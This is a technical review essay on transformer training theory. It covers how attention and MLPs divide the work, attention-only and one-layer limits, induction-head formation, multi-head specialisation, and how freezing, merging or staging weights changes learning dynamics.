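In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) studied what attention and the MLP each learn when a model has both. In their task, a trigger token appears several times in each sequence. Half the time, the next token is a "correct" token, which stays the same within a sequence but changes between sequences. Otherwise, it is a generic token that is the same in every sequence. The model can learn the trigger and generic token as a bigram, like "in the", but it has to find the correct token in the context.

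A two-layer transformer trained on sequences of 256 tokens predicted the generic token about half the time, as it should. Removing the second layer's MLP after training raised the probability of the correct token to about 0.98. The MLP had stored the bigram, and attention had learned to put weight only on correct tokens.

The timing of learning helps explain this split. At the start of training, attention spreads its weight over the whole context, so its output is mostly unrelated to the trigger, while the MLP receives the trigger directly. In a simplified one-layer model, Chen, Bruna and Bietti prove that after one gradient step, the push towards the generic token is weaker in the attention layer than in the feed-forward layer by a factor of about the vocabulary size, given equal learning rates. The feed-forward layer can therefore learn the bigram from far fewer examples. After that, training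 on the remaining error leads attention to favour the correct tokens.

Without an MLP, the attention layer's value matrix has to hold both kinds of information. In a simplified version of this problem, Chen, Bruna and Bietti prove that the generic association ends up in a single direction of the matrix. Researchers can then remove that direction to get clean predictions. Researchers who prove a theorem about an attention-only model may therefore attribute to attention some learning that would happen in the MLP of a complete transformer.

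They saw a similar division in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. Given "Madrid is located in", the model assigned "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" only 0.079. When they simplified some MLP matrices by keeping only their strongest components, the probability of "the" fell to 0.027 and that of "Spain" rose to 0.300. The procedure left most of the MLPs in place, so this doesn't show that the fact about Madrid is stored outside them. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the same method improved three models' results when the prompt had one or two worked examples, but made them slightly worse with the standard eight.

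### Attention-only language models

Removing the MLP can hurt performance on real text much less than these small models suggest, if the attention-only model is deep. In *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained language models without MLPs on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and compared them with the smallest version of GPT-2. The closest match to GPT-2 used ordinary multi-head attention and had almost the same number of weights. The table compares these two models on texts from other collections, without further training, and lower losses are better.

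| | Attention-only | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 122 million | 124 million |
| Layers | 24 | 12 |
| Width | 896 | 768 |
| Loss on WikiText | 4.19 | 4.13 |
| Loss on Penn Treebank | 5.52 | 5.75 |
| Loss on LAMBADA | 4.42 | 4.32 |
| Accuracy on the last word of LAMBADA passages | 38% | 40% |
| Accuracy on missing common nouns in children's books | 86% | 87% |
| Accuracy on missing names in children's books | 82% | 84% |

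GPT-2 does slightly better on every measure except Penn Treebank, and Wang and colleagues report that MLP layers also speed up training. Their conclusion that MLPs contribute "only marginal performance gains" goes further than a comparison at 124 million weights can support, and none of these tests measures how many facts a model has stored. In image classification, their attention-only model reached 69.5% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for a standard vision transformer, but it also had a third fewer weights.

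The attention-only model needed twice as many layers to get this close. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book that revisits the design, also reports that the network must be much deeper to match the usual architecture. Extra layers can partly replace MLPs because each new layer applies another softmax to the results of earlier ones. A one-layer attention-only model has neither the MLP nor the extra depth, so the good results of deep attention-only models don't apply to it.

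Attention heads can even imitate an MLP exactly, for some choices of its nonlinear function. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) proves this and shows how to convert a transformer into an attention-only one. The idea is that a softmax over two scores, x and 0, gives the first a weight of eˣ/(eˣ + 1). If a head attends to the current token with score x and to a blank token with score 0, and copies the value x from the first and 0 from the second, its output is

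x · eˣ/(eˣ + 1)

This is the SiLU function, a smooth version of max(0, x) that many MLPs use. For x = 2 it gives 1.76, and for x = −2 it gives −0.24.

Replacing an MLP with attention heads is very inefficient because each neuron needs its own head. In GPT-3, the MLPs have twice as many weights as the attention layers, but replacing them would take about 500 times as many heads as the model has. In principle, enough heads could restore everything lost by removing the MLP, but a model with a single head loses almost all of the MLP's capacity.

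### Putting the MLP back into the theory

Theorists who include the MLP have to analyze it together with attention, because each changes the other's gradients. In *JoMA*, Tian and colleagues found a relation between the two that lets them eliminate attention from the equations. The relation is easiest to see when attention uses the exponentials of the scores as weights, without dividing by their sum.

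For a given current token, let z_l be the attention score of token l, and let x_l be how often that token occurs in the context. Attention then passes b_l = x_l exp(z_l) to the MLP. Neuron k gives token l the weight v_kl, so its input is Σ_l v_kl b_l. Let g_k be how much a small increase in that input would reduce the loss. Under gradient flow,

dv_kl/dt = average of g_k b_l

dz_l/dt = average of Σ_k g_k v_kl b_l = Σ_k v_kl dv_kl/dt

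The right-hand side of the second equation is the rate of change of half the sum of the squared weights, so

z_l = ½ Σ_k v_kl² + constant

The attention score of a token follows from how strongly the neurons respond to it, so tracking the MLP is enough. This relation holds for any activation function, but the softmax version requires extra assumptions.

This relation also explains why attention first narrows and later widens. For a single nonlinear neuron, Tian and colleagues arrive at the simplified equation

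dv_l/dt = (μ_l − v_l) exp(v_l²/2)

where μ_l is the weight that token l eventually gets. The exponential comes from attention, and makes learning faster for tokens that already get more of it. Suppose two tokens start with equal attention and v = 0, and their final weights are 3 and 2. The first token pulls ahead until it gets about 44 times as much attention as the second. Its weight then stops growing while the other catches up, and the ratio falls to about 12. With a linear activation, the weights have no such limit and attention only narrows. A theory without a nonlinear MLP would therefore miss the second half of the process.

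Xu and Chen follow attention and an MLP through two phases of training, first on sentences that state facts and then on questions. In the first phase, attention learns to ignore irrelevant context within two large gradient steps. The MLP then learns the links between subjects, phrases and answers more slowly, until the loss is nearly optimal.

The second phase shows how a model can store a fact without being able to give it as an answer. The first phase taught the model to expect one of the interchangeable phrases, such as "was born in", after each subject. A question contains the subject and a marker for the question format, but no phrase, and the correct next token is the answer. Fine-tuning on questions has to teach the model not to predict the phrases after this marker.

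Each fine-tuning question corrects only the phrases the model had learned for the question's subject. Once the questions cover enough phrases, the model can also answer questions about subjects left out of fine-tuning. The model can still output any phrase they missed instead of the correct answer, in which case the MLP still stores the fact but the question doesn't retrieve it.

If there are r phrases in total, the main facts appear with K of them each, and fine-tuning uses f questions, Xu and Chen prove that under certain conditions the error rate on the remaining questions is at most

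r · exp(−fK²/(2r²))

With 20 phrases, 200 questions and five phrases per fact, the bound is about 4%. With one phrase per fact it is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. They also prove that when fK is too small compared with r, the error can stay above a fixed level however well the model learned the facts. In their experiments, accuracy rose with K and f and fell with r in both the one-layer model and a 12-layer GPT-2 trained on the same data. An attention-only version of this theory would have to store the facts in the value matrix, and it is unclear whether fine-tuning would reach them in the same way.

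*How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning* restores the MLP so that the model can learn nonlinear rules. The model sees pairs of inputs and outputs in the prompt and has to predict the output for a new input. With one layer of linear attention and no MLP, the prediction is always proportional to the new input, so reversing the input's sign reverses the prediction's sign. Such a model can't learn a rule like y = |x|, however many examples it gets.

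Adding an MLP after the attention layer removes this restriction. The paper proves that, in the limit of large inputs, long prompts, many training examples and wide MLPs, the error of the combined model matches that of a polynomial of limited degree. This lets the researchers calculate how much the MLP helps. In simulations, the combined model clearly beat the linear model on nonlinear tasks. To make the proof possible, the researchers merge the attention weights into the first layer, train that layer for only one gradient step, and then fit the output layer separately.

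## When are one layer and one head too few?

A one-layer transformer can copy a token from earlier in the text, but it is poor at choosing which token to copy based on the one just before it. A two-layer transformer can do this easily with an induction head. Extra heads help when a task needs several attention patterns at once. Heads also influence each other during training, which researchers cannot study in a single-head model.

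### How two layers find the next token

Suppose the text is "A B C A", where each letter is a token. B followed the first A, so an induction head should now raise the score of B.

The first layer has a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token. The residual stream at B then includes a mark meaning "after A", the stream at C includes "after B", and the stream at the last A includes "after C". In the second layer, the induction head at the last A compares its own token with these marks. Only the mark at B matches, so the head attends to B and copies it to the output. If B has a score of 5 and the other three positions have 0, B gets 98% of the attention.

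With subscripts for the two layers, the second-layer match score of token i is

sᵢ = (Etᵢ)ᵀK₂ᵀQ₂Et + (O₁V₁Etᵢ₋₁)ᵀK₂ᵀQ₂Et

ignoring position vectors and whatever the first layer adds to the current token. The first term compares token i itself with the current token, as in a one-layer model. The second compares the token before i with the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head becomes part of another head's keys. Heads can also compose through queries (Q-composition) or values (V-composition). In V-composition, the second head copies something that the first head has already copied, so the pair acts like an additional "virtual" head.

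In the two-layer attention-only model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, one first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads used its output in their keys. To test whether the second-layer heads were induction heads, the researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which tokens usually follow each other doesn't help on such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the right tokens to copy. When the current token has not appeared before, an induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect. Removing the virtual heads' contribution changed this model's loss very little.

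Elhage and colleagues measured composition by multiplying the weight matrices of two heads and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the separate matrices. Their original diagram showed significant K-composition with one first-layer head, the previous-token head, and no other composition. They later published a correction because a bug had caused the matrices to be multiplied in the wrong order. The corrected diagram still shows that link, but it also shows that two of the induction heads depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Even this small model therefore learned something more complicated than the minimal circuit most theory describes.

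### How large would one layer have to be?

In a one-layer model, the key of B depends only on B and its position, so it is the same whether A or C came before it. The model can partly make up for this by learning which tokens tend to follow A, as in the "Ralph" example, but that doesn't work for new pairs.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that one layer can do the general task only if it is very large. A simple version of their argument uses a text of n token pairs. One pair starts with A and all the others start with C, and the second token of each pair is 0 or 1. The text ends with another A, and the model has to output the digit that followed the first A.

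Each head computes a sum of values weighted by the exponentials of the scores, and divides it by the sum of those exponentials. If the values have length m, the digits contribute m numbers to the first sum and one number to the second. These contributions don't depend on where the first A is, because the model computes each digit's key and value from the digit and its position alone. With h heads, everything the last position receives about the digits therefore fits into h(m + 1) numbers. But moving the first A changes which digit is correct, so the same numbers must contain enough information to recover any of the n digits. If each number has p bits,

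h(m + 1)p ≥ n

An MLP after the attention layer doesn't help, because it gets all its information about the digits from that layer. A two-layer transformer can do the task with a size that grows only with the logarithm of n.

The bound mainly matters for long texts. One head with values of length 128 and 16-bit numbers can pass on 2,064 bits, so the bound allows it to handle up to 2,064 pairs. In practice, though, one-layer models fail on much shorter texts.

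### How training builds the circuit

Bietti and colleagues designed a task in which a model can store some knowledge in its weights but has to get the rest from the context. The sequences are 256 characters long and mostly follow the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare's plays. The exceptions are a few trigger characters, for which the next character is fixed within a sequence but varies between sequences. In one sequence, for example, "b" might follow every "a" and "s" every "t". After a trigger's first appearance, the model can predict what follows it by looking back at that appearance.

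A two-layer transformer with one head per layer predicted these characters with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached only about 55%. The bound doesn't explain this failure, because with 65 different characters a whole sequence contains at most about 1,540 bits, which one head of width 128 could pass on. Bietti and colleagues suggest that a single attention layer has trouble with relations between three tokens, here the trigger, its earlier appearance and the character after it.

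To follow the learning, they simplified the two-layer model by fixing many of its weights. Three of the matrices that still train make up the induction head, and each can work as a linear associative memory:

K₁ = Σ pₜpₜ₋₁ᵀ

K₂ = Σ eₖ(O₁V₁eₖ)ᵀ

O₂ = Σ uₖ(V₂eₖ)ᵀ

pₜ is the vector for position t, and eₖ and uₖ are the input and output embeddings of token k. K₁ links each position to the one before it, which gives the previous-token head. K₂ links each token to the mark "after this token". O₂ turns the copied token into a prediction. O₁ and V₁ are fixed random matrices. Multiplying an embedding by them gives a new vector almost at right angles to the original, so the model can distinguish "A" from "after A" without training these matrices.

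Bietti and colleagues trained this model on the trigger pairs alone, and froze different matrices for the first 300 steps to see which depend on which. Training K₁ and K₂ did not help until O₂ had learned its associations. O₂ could learn them while attention was still nearly uniform, because when a trigger appears again, the character that follows it is always somewhere in the context, while other characters are no more common than usual. Over many sequences, the average of the context therefore favours the correct character, although the predictions are still poor. Once O₂ has learned the associations, attending to the correct character reduces the loss, so K₂ gets a useful gradient, and K₁ is easiest to learn last.

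When all parts of the model were trained together on all the characters, it learned the general letter pairs before the induction head. Using fewer triggers, rarer triggers or triggers that varied between sequences slowed learning of the induction head further.

The theorem covers much less than these simulations. It applies to a simplified setting with unlimited data, where three gradient steps, on O₂, then K₂, then K₁, are enough to learn the induction head. The researchers chose this order for the proof, so the evidence that ordinary training follows a similar order comes from the experiments.

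Nichani, Damian and Lee prove a related result for a wider class of data, again with a simplified two-layer model trained one layer at a time. Each token depends on one earlier token, its parent. The parents' positions are the same in every sequence, but the probability of each token given its parent changes between sequences, so the model has to estimate it from the context. They prove that the first attention layer learns to attend from each token to its parent. If the parent is always the previous token, the model learns an induction head.

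The proof works because the gradient is larger for pairs of positions whose tokens carry more information about each other. Suppose the tokens are zeros and ones, equally common, and each equals its parent with probability 0.9. It then equals its grandparent with probability 0.82. The parent gives 0.53 bits of information about the token and the grandparent only 0.32, so the gradient is larger for the parent.

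Neither theorem describes how long the model relies on simpler statistics before the induction head appears. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) studies this with a prediction target that combines an induction head with a 4-gram, a rule that predicts the next token from the last three. The paper proves that learning goes through four phases:

1. The model learns part of the 4-gram.
2. Learning of the induction head stalls on a plateau.
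3. The induction head emerges.
4. Both parts converge.

This theorem is about a model with only six trainable parameters, trained one layer at a time. The paper also includes an experiment on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but the theorem does not cover such text.

The plateau may have the same cause as the slow start in deep linear networks, where each layer learns slowly while the other is weak. The parts of an induction head also depend on each other, whereas a 4-gram model only needs to attend to fixed positions.

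One head per layer is enough for the basic induction head, but *How Transformers Get Rich* finds that more heads are useful for matching several preceding tokens instead of one. For example, after "the red", a model could look for earlier occurrences of "the red" and ignore those where "red" follows a different word.

### What one head cannot do

A single head produces one weighted average per position, which is not enough for some simple tasks, such as adding the largest and smallest numbers in a list. For the list 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, a head whose scores are 20 times each number returns about 0.90, and a head whose scores are −20 times each number returns about 0.11. Their sum is close to the correct answer of 1. A single head would have to represent both the largest and smallest numbers in one average.

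Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, use this example to introduce a class of tasks in which the model has to extract D separate features from a sequence and combine them. They prove that D heads are enough for a one-layer transformer with an MLP to do this efficiently. With fewer heads, the number of weights needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)ᵏ. For s heads with vectors of length n and a sequence of length T,

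k = (T/4 − s − D + 1) / ((n + 1)s + 1) − 1

For two features and one head with vectors of length 2, k is 6.5 at T = 128 and 62.5 at T = 1,024. At T = 128, halving the error multiplies the minimum size by about 90. Wider heads make the bound much weaker. With vectors of length 64, k is about 2.8 at T = 1,024 and negative at T = 128, where the bound gives no useful minimum.

A single head can also avoid the problem if its vectors are long enough to hold the whole sequence, because the MLP can then do all the computation. This is impractical for long sequences and impossible in a model without an MLP.

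Yu and colleagues tested this on a task that adds up four separate maxima. With fewer than four heads, the error grew with the length of the sequence. With four, it fell to around one part in a million and no longer grew with length. They saw similar changes at about 12 heads in a two-layer model for text retrieval, and at about 10 in a four-layer model for image classification. Adding heads to these two models also made them wider, so some of the improvement may come from their size. On the four-maxima task, the pattern was similar when the total width stayed nearly constant.

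### Trading heads for layers

Yu and colleagues conjecture that a deeper model with L layers and h heads per layer needs at least D heads in total, so Lh must be at least D. An older experiment tested a similar exchange of heads for layers in full transformers. Liu, Liu and Han (2021), in *Multi-head or Single-head?*, rearranged the heads of three models into more layers with one head each. They also divided each MLP among the new layers, which kept the number of weights and the amount of computation almost the same.

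| Model and test | Several heads per layer | One head per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-base, layers in encoder and decoder | 6 + 6, with 8 heads | 48 + 48 |
| English–German translation (BLEU score) | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| BERT-base, layers | 12, with 12 heads | 144 |
| MNLI, deciding whether one sentence implies another | 84.4% | 85.6% |
| SQuAD 2.0, answering questions (F1 score) | 80.4 | 82.4 |
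| BERT-large, layers | 24, with 16 heads | 384 |
| MNLI | 86.3% | 87.7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | 84.3 | 85.7 |

The single-head models did better on all these tests, but they were harder to train. Two of the three failed to converge until Liu and colleagues used a special method to choose the starting weights, and the translation model took about twice as long to train as the original. They conclude that the main advantage of multiple heads is stable training, since the same number of heads fits into fewer layers.

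These results don't justify using one head in a shallow model, because the single-head models had up to 384 layers, so later heads could use the output of earlier ones. The problems with training also matter to theorists, because if the number of heads per layer affects whether a model trains at all, using only one head could change the results of a study of training.

### How heads compete and divide the work

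Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, asked whether heads specialize from the start. In their synthetic data, the next token depends on the previous 12, in three groups of four whose influence weakens with distance. A one-layer transformer with three heads can give each group its own head.

At first, all three heads learned to attend to the most recent group. One then moved to the second group, and later another moved to the third. Over the same stages, the model's predictions resembled those of a model that could see only four earlier tokens, then eight, and finally all 12. Removing layer normalisation and residual connections, and merging the key and query matrices, made little difference to this pattern.

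The stages depend on differences between the heads and between the groups. When the heads started out identical, they stayed identical, and the model learned only the first pattern. When all the groups were equally important, the model learned one pattern first and then the other two together. Models trained on smaller datasets went through fewer stages before their results on new data stopped improving.

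Yüksel and colleagues analyse gradient flow on a simpler regression task. The inputs are independent, each pattern uses a single position, and attention depends only on position. If h heads start out identical and slightly favour the strongest pattern, which has strength m₁, they all learn to attend to its position, and each head's value matrix applies the pattern with strength m₁/h. Heads that start out almost identical stay close for a time that grows with the logarithm of one over their initial difference.

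Identical heads behave like a single head, apart from differences in how fast the attention and value weights change. A single-head model can therefore describe the first stage of training well, when the heads are identical, but not what happens once a head starts to differ from the others.

When one head starts to move, the others have to correct for it. Let V₁ and V₂ be the value matrices for the first and second patterns, each at strength one. Suppose m₁ = 3 and there are three heads, so each starts with the value matrix V₁. One head then moves 40% of its attention to the second position, and its value matrix becomes V₁ + 0.5V₂. Because the other 60% of its attention is still on the first position, it also applies the second pattern there by mistake, with strength 0.3. The best correction is for each of the other heads to have the value matrix

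½(3V₁ − 0.6(V₁ + 0.5V₂)) = 1.2V₁ − 0.15V₂

Together, the two negative terms cancel the mistake. As the moving head shifts the rest of its attention, the correction becomes unnecessary and fades. Yüksel and colleagues saw the same negative terms in a simplified transformer trained on the original task. They point out that an analysis would miss this cooperation if it froze some of the weights or treated each head separately.

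The proof that the moving head learns the second pattern assumes that the other heads adjust almost immediately and that the starting weights are already slightly biased towards that pattern. The theorems therefore only partly explain the full sequence of stages, which was observed in experiments on a transformer.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* also finds a shared phase followed by specialisation in its solvable model. Each input is a list of random noise vectors, one of which also contains a signal. The signal's direction can vary between lists, and the model has to output the vector that contains it. Each head has one trainable vector for computing its scores, and the model averages the heads' outputs with equal weight.

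The paper proves that all the heads first learn the average direction of the signal and specialise later. As they specialise, they learn the directions in which the signal varies, starting with the one in which it varies most. The order of these later stages rests partly on approximate arguments and simulations. In one simulation, specialisation began about ten times later than the first phase of learning.

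Several heads can cause a problem in this model. Suppose there are five vectors and two heads, one for each of two opposite signals. The first head gives the correct vector a score of 5 and the others 0, while the second head gives it −5 and the others 0. Because softmax weights must add up to one, the second head spreads nearly all of its weight over the four wrong vectors. When the two heads' weights are averaged, the correct vector has a weight of only 0.49, and the squared error in the weights is 0.33.

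The paper proposes dividing by the sum of the exponentials across all heads instead of the sum within each head. The first head then dominates because its largest score is much higher. In the example, the correct vector gets a weight of 0.95, and the squared error falls to about 0.003. The researchers call this the Bayes-softmax and prove that it can make the best possible predictions if there is one head for each possible signal. With the ordinary softmax, some error always remains if the signal can point in opposite directions.

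Giving each head a fixed weight doesn't solve the problem, because the useful head changes from one input to the next. But in the model of Yüksel and colleagues, every head is useful for every input, and spare heads can share a pattern. Redundant heads are also harmless in models of regression from examples in the prompt, given enough data. A full transformer might filter out the noise with its value matrices or MLPs, which the solvable model lacks.

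## What changes when weights are merged, frozen or trained in turn?

A simplification can leave every part of a transformer in place and still change how it learns. Two trainable numbers are enough to show this. Suppose attention has to choose between a right token, whose value is v, and a wrong token, whose value is 0. The right token gets the attention weight σ(w) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), so the output is σ(w)v. The target is 1, the loss is half the squared error, and w and v both start at 0, which gives the right token half of the attention. Under gradient flow,

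dv/dt = (1 − σ(w)v) σ(w)

dw/dt = (1 − σ(w)v) v σ(w)(1 − σ(w))

The equation for w contains the factor v, so attention can't change until the value has changed. At the start, v grows at a rate of 0.5 while w stays constant. Later both grow, and training ends with attention of about 0.63 and v of about 1.58, which multiply to 1.

When v is frozen at 1 and only w trains, attention moves at once, and it must approach 1 because the output is now just σ(w). The output also takes much longer to reach 0.9, about 71 units of time compared with about 6 when both numbers train.

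When v and w train in turn, the result depends on when v stops. If v trains alone until the loss is zero, it reaches 2, and attention stays at 0.5 because no error remains to correct. If v stops at 1.25 and w trains from there, attention rises to 0.8. Every version can fit the target, but someone who studied only the version with v frozen would conclude that attention moves immediately and ends up entirely on one token, and neither happens when both numbers train.

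Theorists freeze weights to make a proof possible, but this is an assumption whose effects need checking. In experiments, researchers freeze part of a model to find out what it contributes, which they measure by the change in the model's performance.

### Merged and separate keys and queries

Merging the key and query matrices leaves the match scores the same but changes the gradients. Zhang and colleagues worked out the consequences for linear attention trained on regression from examples in the prompt. In each prompt, a hidden linear rule links the example inputs x to their outputs y, and z is the new input. The examples affect the prediction only through β, the average of yx over the prompt. If head h has a merged matrix Uₕ and a value weight vₕ, the prediction is

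ŷ = Σₕ vₕ βᵀUₕz

With separate keys and queries in their narrowest form, each head has one key vector kₕ and one query vector qₕ:

ŷ = Σₕ vₕ (βᵀkₕ)(qₕᵀz)

The merged model multiplies two trainable quantities, and Zhang and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose inputs are products of the entries of β and z. Such networks usually learn several patterns one after another, but this one outputs a single number, so it has only one pattern to learn. Gradient flow can stop only when all weights are zero or when it reaches the best solution. When the weights start small, the loss therefore stays on one plateau and then drops once.

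The separate model behaves differently because a head with one key and one query vector can fit only one direction of the input. If the inputs vary in D independent directions, training could stop at 2ᴰ solutions, one for each set of directions the model could learn. When training starts from small weights, it visits D + 1 of these solutions, adding directions in order from the largest variance to the smallest. The loss has D plateaus, each followed by a drop.

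Each plateau lasts until another head grows. A head's value, key and query all start near zero, and each one's gradient is proportional to the product of the other two. While the head is small, its value weight approximately follows

τ dv/dt = λ²v²

where λ is the variance in the direction it is learning. From a starting value v₀, it needs a time of about τ/(λ²v₀) to escape. One of the simulations had variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. By this estimate, the last direction takes 16 times as long as the first. With very long prompts, the loss on each plateau is the sum of the variances still to be learned, so it would fall from 1 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and finally 0.

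The size of the starting weights also matters more in the separate model. Making them ten times smaller makes its plateaus about ten times longer. In the merged model, the same change only adds a fixed amount of time, because the plateau's length grows with the logarithm of one over the starting size. With large enough starting weights, the plateaus disappear from both models.

Both models end at the same solution. But if training stops early, the separate model performs regression using only the directions it has learned so far. The merged model has no intermediate stages. Zhang and colleagues consider the separate model closer to practical transformers, whose ability to learn from the prompt keeps developing throughout training. In simulations, they also replaced linear attention with softmax attention and again saw one drop in loss with merged matrices and several with separate ones.

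Real heads have more than one key and query vector, which makes the two models more alike. All the key–query pairs in a head share its value weights, so once these have grown, the remaining pairs grow quickly. With eight directions, training showed eight clear plateaus for heads with one pair, four for heads with two pairs and two for heads with four.

This may explain why *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024), which also compared merged and separate matrices in linear attention, found similar training dynamics for both. The separate version had lower error on new data when training data was scarce, and learned slightly faster when it was plentiful. The paper cites these results to justify using a merged matrix. But several plateaus appear only when the starting weights are small and the heads are narrow, so a comparison under other conditions doesn't rule them out.

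### Training the parts in turn

Theorists who study networks without attention often take a single gradient step on the first layer, which can be enough for it to learn useful features, and then train the output layer to convergence. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* examines whether one step on the attention weights would work the same way in a single-head, one-layer transformer.

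The task is to decide whether a string of any length contains a target symbol, which the model has to identify from labelled examples. The model has one attention score and one output weight for each of the d symbols in the alphabet. It solves the task when the target gets nearly all the attention wherever it appears and is the only symbol with a positive output weight.

The paper proves that training only the output weights fails for at least one target symbol, whatever the fixed attention scores are. With uniform attention, for example, a single target in a string of 100 symbols gets 1% of the attention and a string made up only of targets gives them 100%, but the model should give the same answer for both. Training only the attention scores also fails for some target, and so does taking one attention step of any size from uniform attention and then training the output weights. As in the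 two-number example, attention gets no useful gradient until the output weights distinguish the target from other symbols.

Adding one step on the output weights at the start solves the problem. The paper proves that the resulting three-stage plan learns every target symbol to any desired accuracy. The single attention step must be so large that it replaces a long period of ordinary training. For 50 symbols and a loss of 0.01, the theorem's conditions require a step size above 20,000.

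The researchers also compared several plans on six tasks. The table shows accuracy on new data, except in the last column, which shows loss.

| Training plan | Contains a symbol | Contains either of two | Contains both of two | Even pairs | Recall from the prompt | Regression on one token (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
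| Output only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| One attention step, then output | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| One output step, one attention step | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| One output step, one attention step, then output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The exception is the task of checking for both of two symbols. One head can't do it, so the researchers used four, and allowed more than one step whenever they trained attention. Training attention alone did about as well as the three-stage plan. The researchers suggest that with four heads and random output weights, some heads happen to favour a target symbol, so attention has a useful gradient from the start. The order of training may therefore matter most in models with few heads.

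Ordinary training differs from the three-stage plan even where both succeed. On the string tasks, the output weight for the target can grow too large and then shrink as attention concentrates. Freezing the output weights during the attention step prevents this overshoot. The paper says its analysis can't explain the overshoot. On the even-pairs task, the output weights are ahead of attention only briefly, and attention finishes first.

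### When training separates the parts by itself

Training in stages is easier to justify if ordinary training already changes one part of the model before another. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) derives this pattern for small starting weights. Its one-layer model has an MLP and separate key and query matrices, and it sorts sequences into two classes.

Suppose all the weights are about ε in size. While attention is nearly uniform, the output is roughly the average token multiplied by the value matrix and the two MLP matrices, so its size is proportional to ε³. The effect of the keys and queries involves those three matrices plus the key and query matrices, so it is proportional to ε⁵. The gradient for a matrix has one less factor of ε than the term it comes from, so it is proportional to ε² for the value and MLP matrices and ε⁴ for the key and query matrices. With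 ε = 0.01, the key and query gradients are about 10,000 times smaller than the others.

In the first stage, the value and MLP weights grow while attention barely changes. Under an extra condition on how the weights line up, Chen and Luo prove that the value matrix becomes dominated by one direction, set by the difference between the tokens of the two classes. In the second stage, the value and MLP weights have almost settled, and the keys and queries follow

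dW_Q/dt = F W_K

dW_K/dt = Fᵀ W_Q

where the matrix F depends on the data and the weights that have settled. The largest singular value of F determines which direction grows fastest. If its two largest singular values are 2 and 1, then after five units of time the leading direction has grown about 148 times as much as the next. The key and query matrices therefore come to depend almost entirely on one direction.

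The proof derives the slow start of attention but assumes that, at the beginning of the second stage, the other weights settle while the keys and queries are still small. Chen and Luo support this assumption with experiments on synthetic data. They also trained a two-layer transformer without layer normalisation on WikiText and saw the stages in the same order. The theory covers only tasks with two classes.

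Attention also learns slowly at first in other models. In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen and colleagues prove that the key and query matrices stay close to their small starting values while the embeddings and output weights grow, because the gradient for attention vanishes when all weights are zero. In the one-layer model of Chen, Bruna and Bietti, whose trainable matrices all start at zero, the value matrix also learns while attention is still almost uniform. These results make it reasonable to train the output side first in a proof, but only when the starting weights are small and only early in training.

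Training several layers in turn needs a separate justification, because each layer changes the input to the next. Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, note that earlier theories of multilayer softmax attention trained one layer at a time. They prove convergence for any number of layers trained together, but simplify the model and data instead. Each layer has one head, a merged key–query matrix and no MLP. The tokens are independent draws from one normal distribution, and a fixed linear rule plus noise produces the outputs. With many such tokens, the softmax average is almost a linear function of the current token, which makes the problem much easier. The proof also requires a special version of gradient descent that rescales each layer's weights, so it doesn't show how ordinary gradient descent would train the same model.

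### Simplifications that training preserves

Some simplifications last throughout training without freezing any weights. For example, Zhang and colleagues set some blocks of the value, key and merged matrices to zero at the start and prove that gradient flow keeps them at zero. The possible weights with those blocks at zero form an invariant set, which means that a model that starts in the set stays in it throughout training. Theorists can therefore study this smaller set without changing how the model trains.

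In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Musat, Pimentel and colleagues prove that such a set exists for a broad class of tasks in which the next token depends on short blocks of tokens in the prompt. The class includes the recall tasks that induction heads solve and tasks that need several lookups in a row. The proof applies to attention-only models with any number of layers and heads.

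The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose that swapping any two of 50 tokens everywhere in the data makes no difference on average. If a 50-by-50 table of match scores is also unchanged by these swaps, then so is its average gradient. The gradient's diagonal entries are therefore all equal, and so are its off-diagonal entries. A table that starts with this structure keeps it throughout training, so two numbers are enough to describe it instead of 2,500.

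Musat and colleagues extend this argument to tokens that come in associated pairs and to blocks that can appear at any position. The matrices in their invariant set are sums of simple operations, such as attending to the previous position or matching a token with its associated partner. For a two-layer model with one head per layer, 28 numbers describe the merged key–query matrices and the output layer. In an experiment, most of the learning involved only four of these numbers. Three made up an induction head, and the fourth stored the memorised pairs. When they restricted the weights to the four corresponding directions after every training step, the model learned in nearly the same way as without the restriction.

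All four numbers can change at once, so this approach captures competition that a staged analysis would miss. The model memorises the usual pairs first. These give the right answer for many sequences, which then stop contributing to the induction head's gradient. Suppose 20% of queries involve rare tokens that the model can't memorise, and 10% of the others have an unusual partner in the prompt. Once the model has memorised the usual pairs, the induction head's gradient is about 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% of what it would otherwise be.

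In a three-layer model, any of the three pairs of layers could form an induction head. Which pair did so depended on the starting weights, including some outside that pair.

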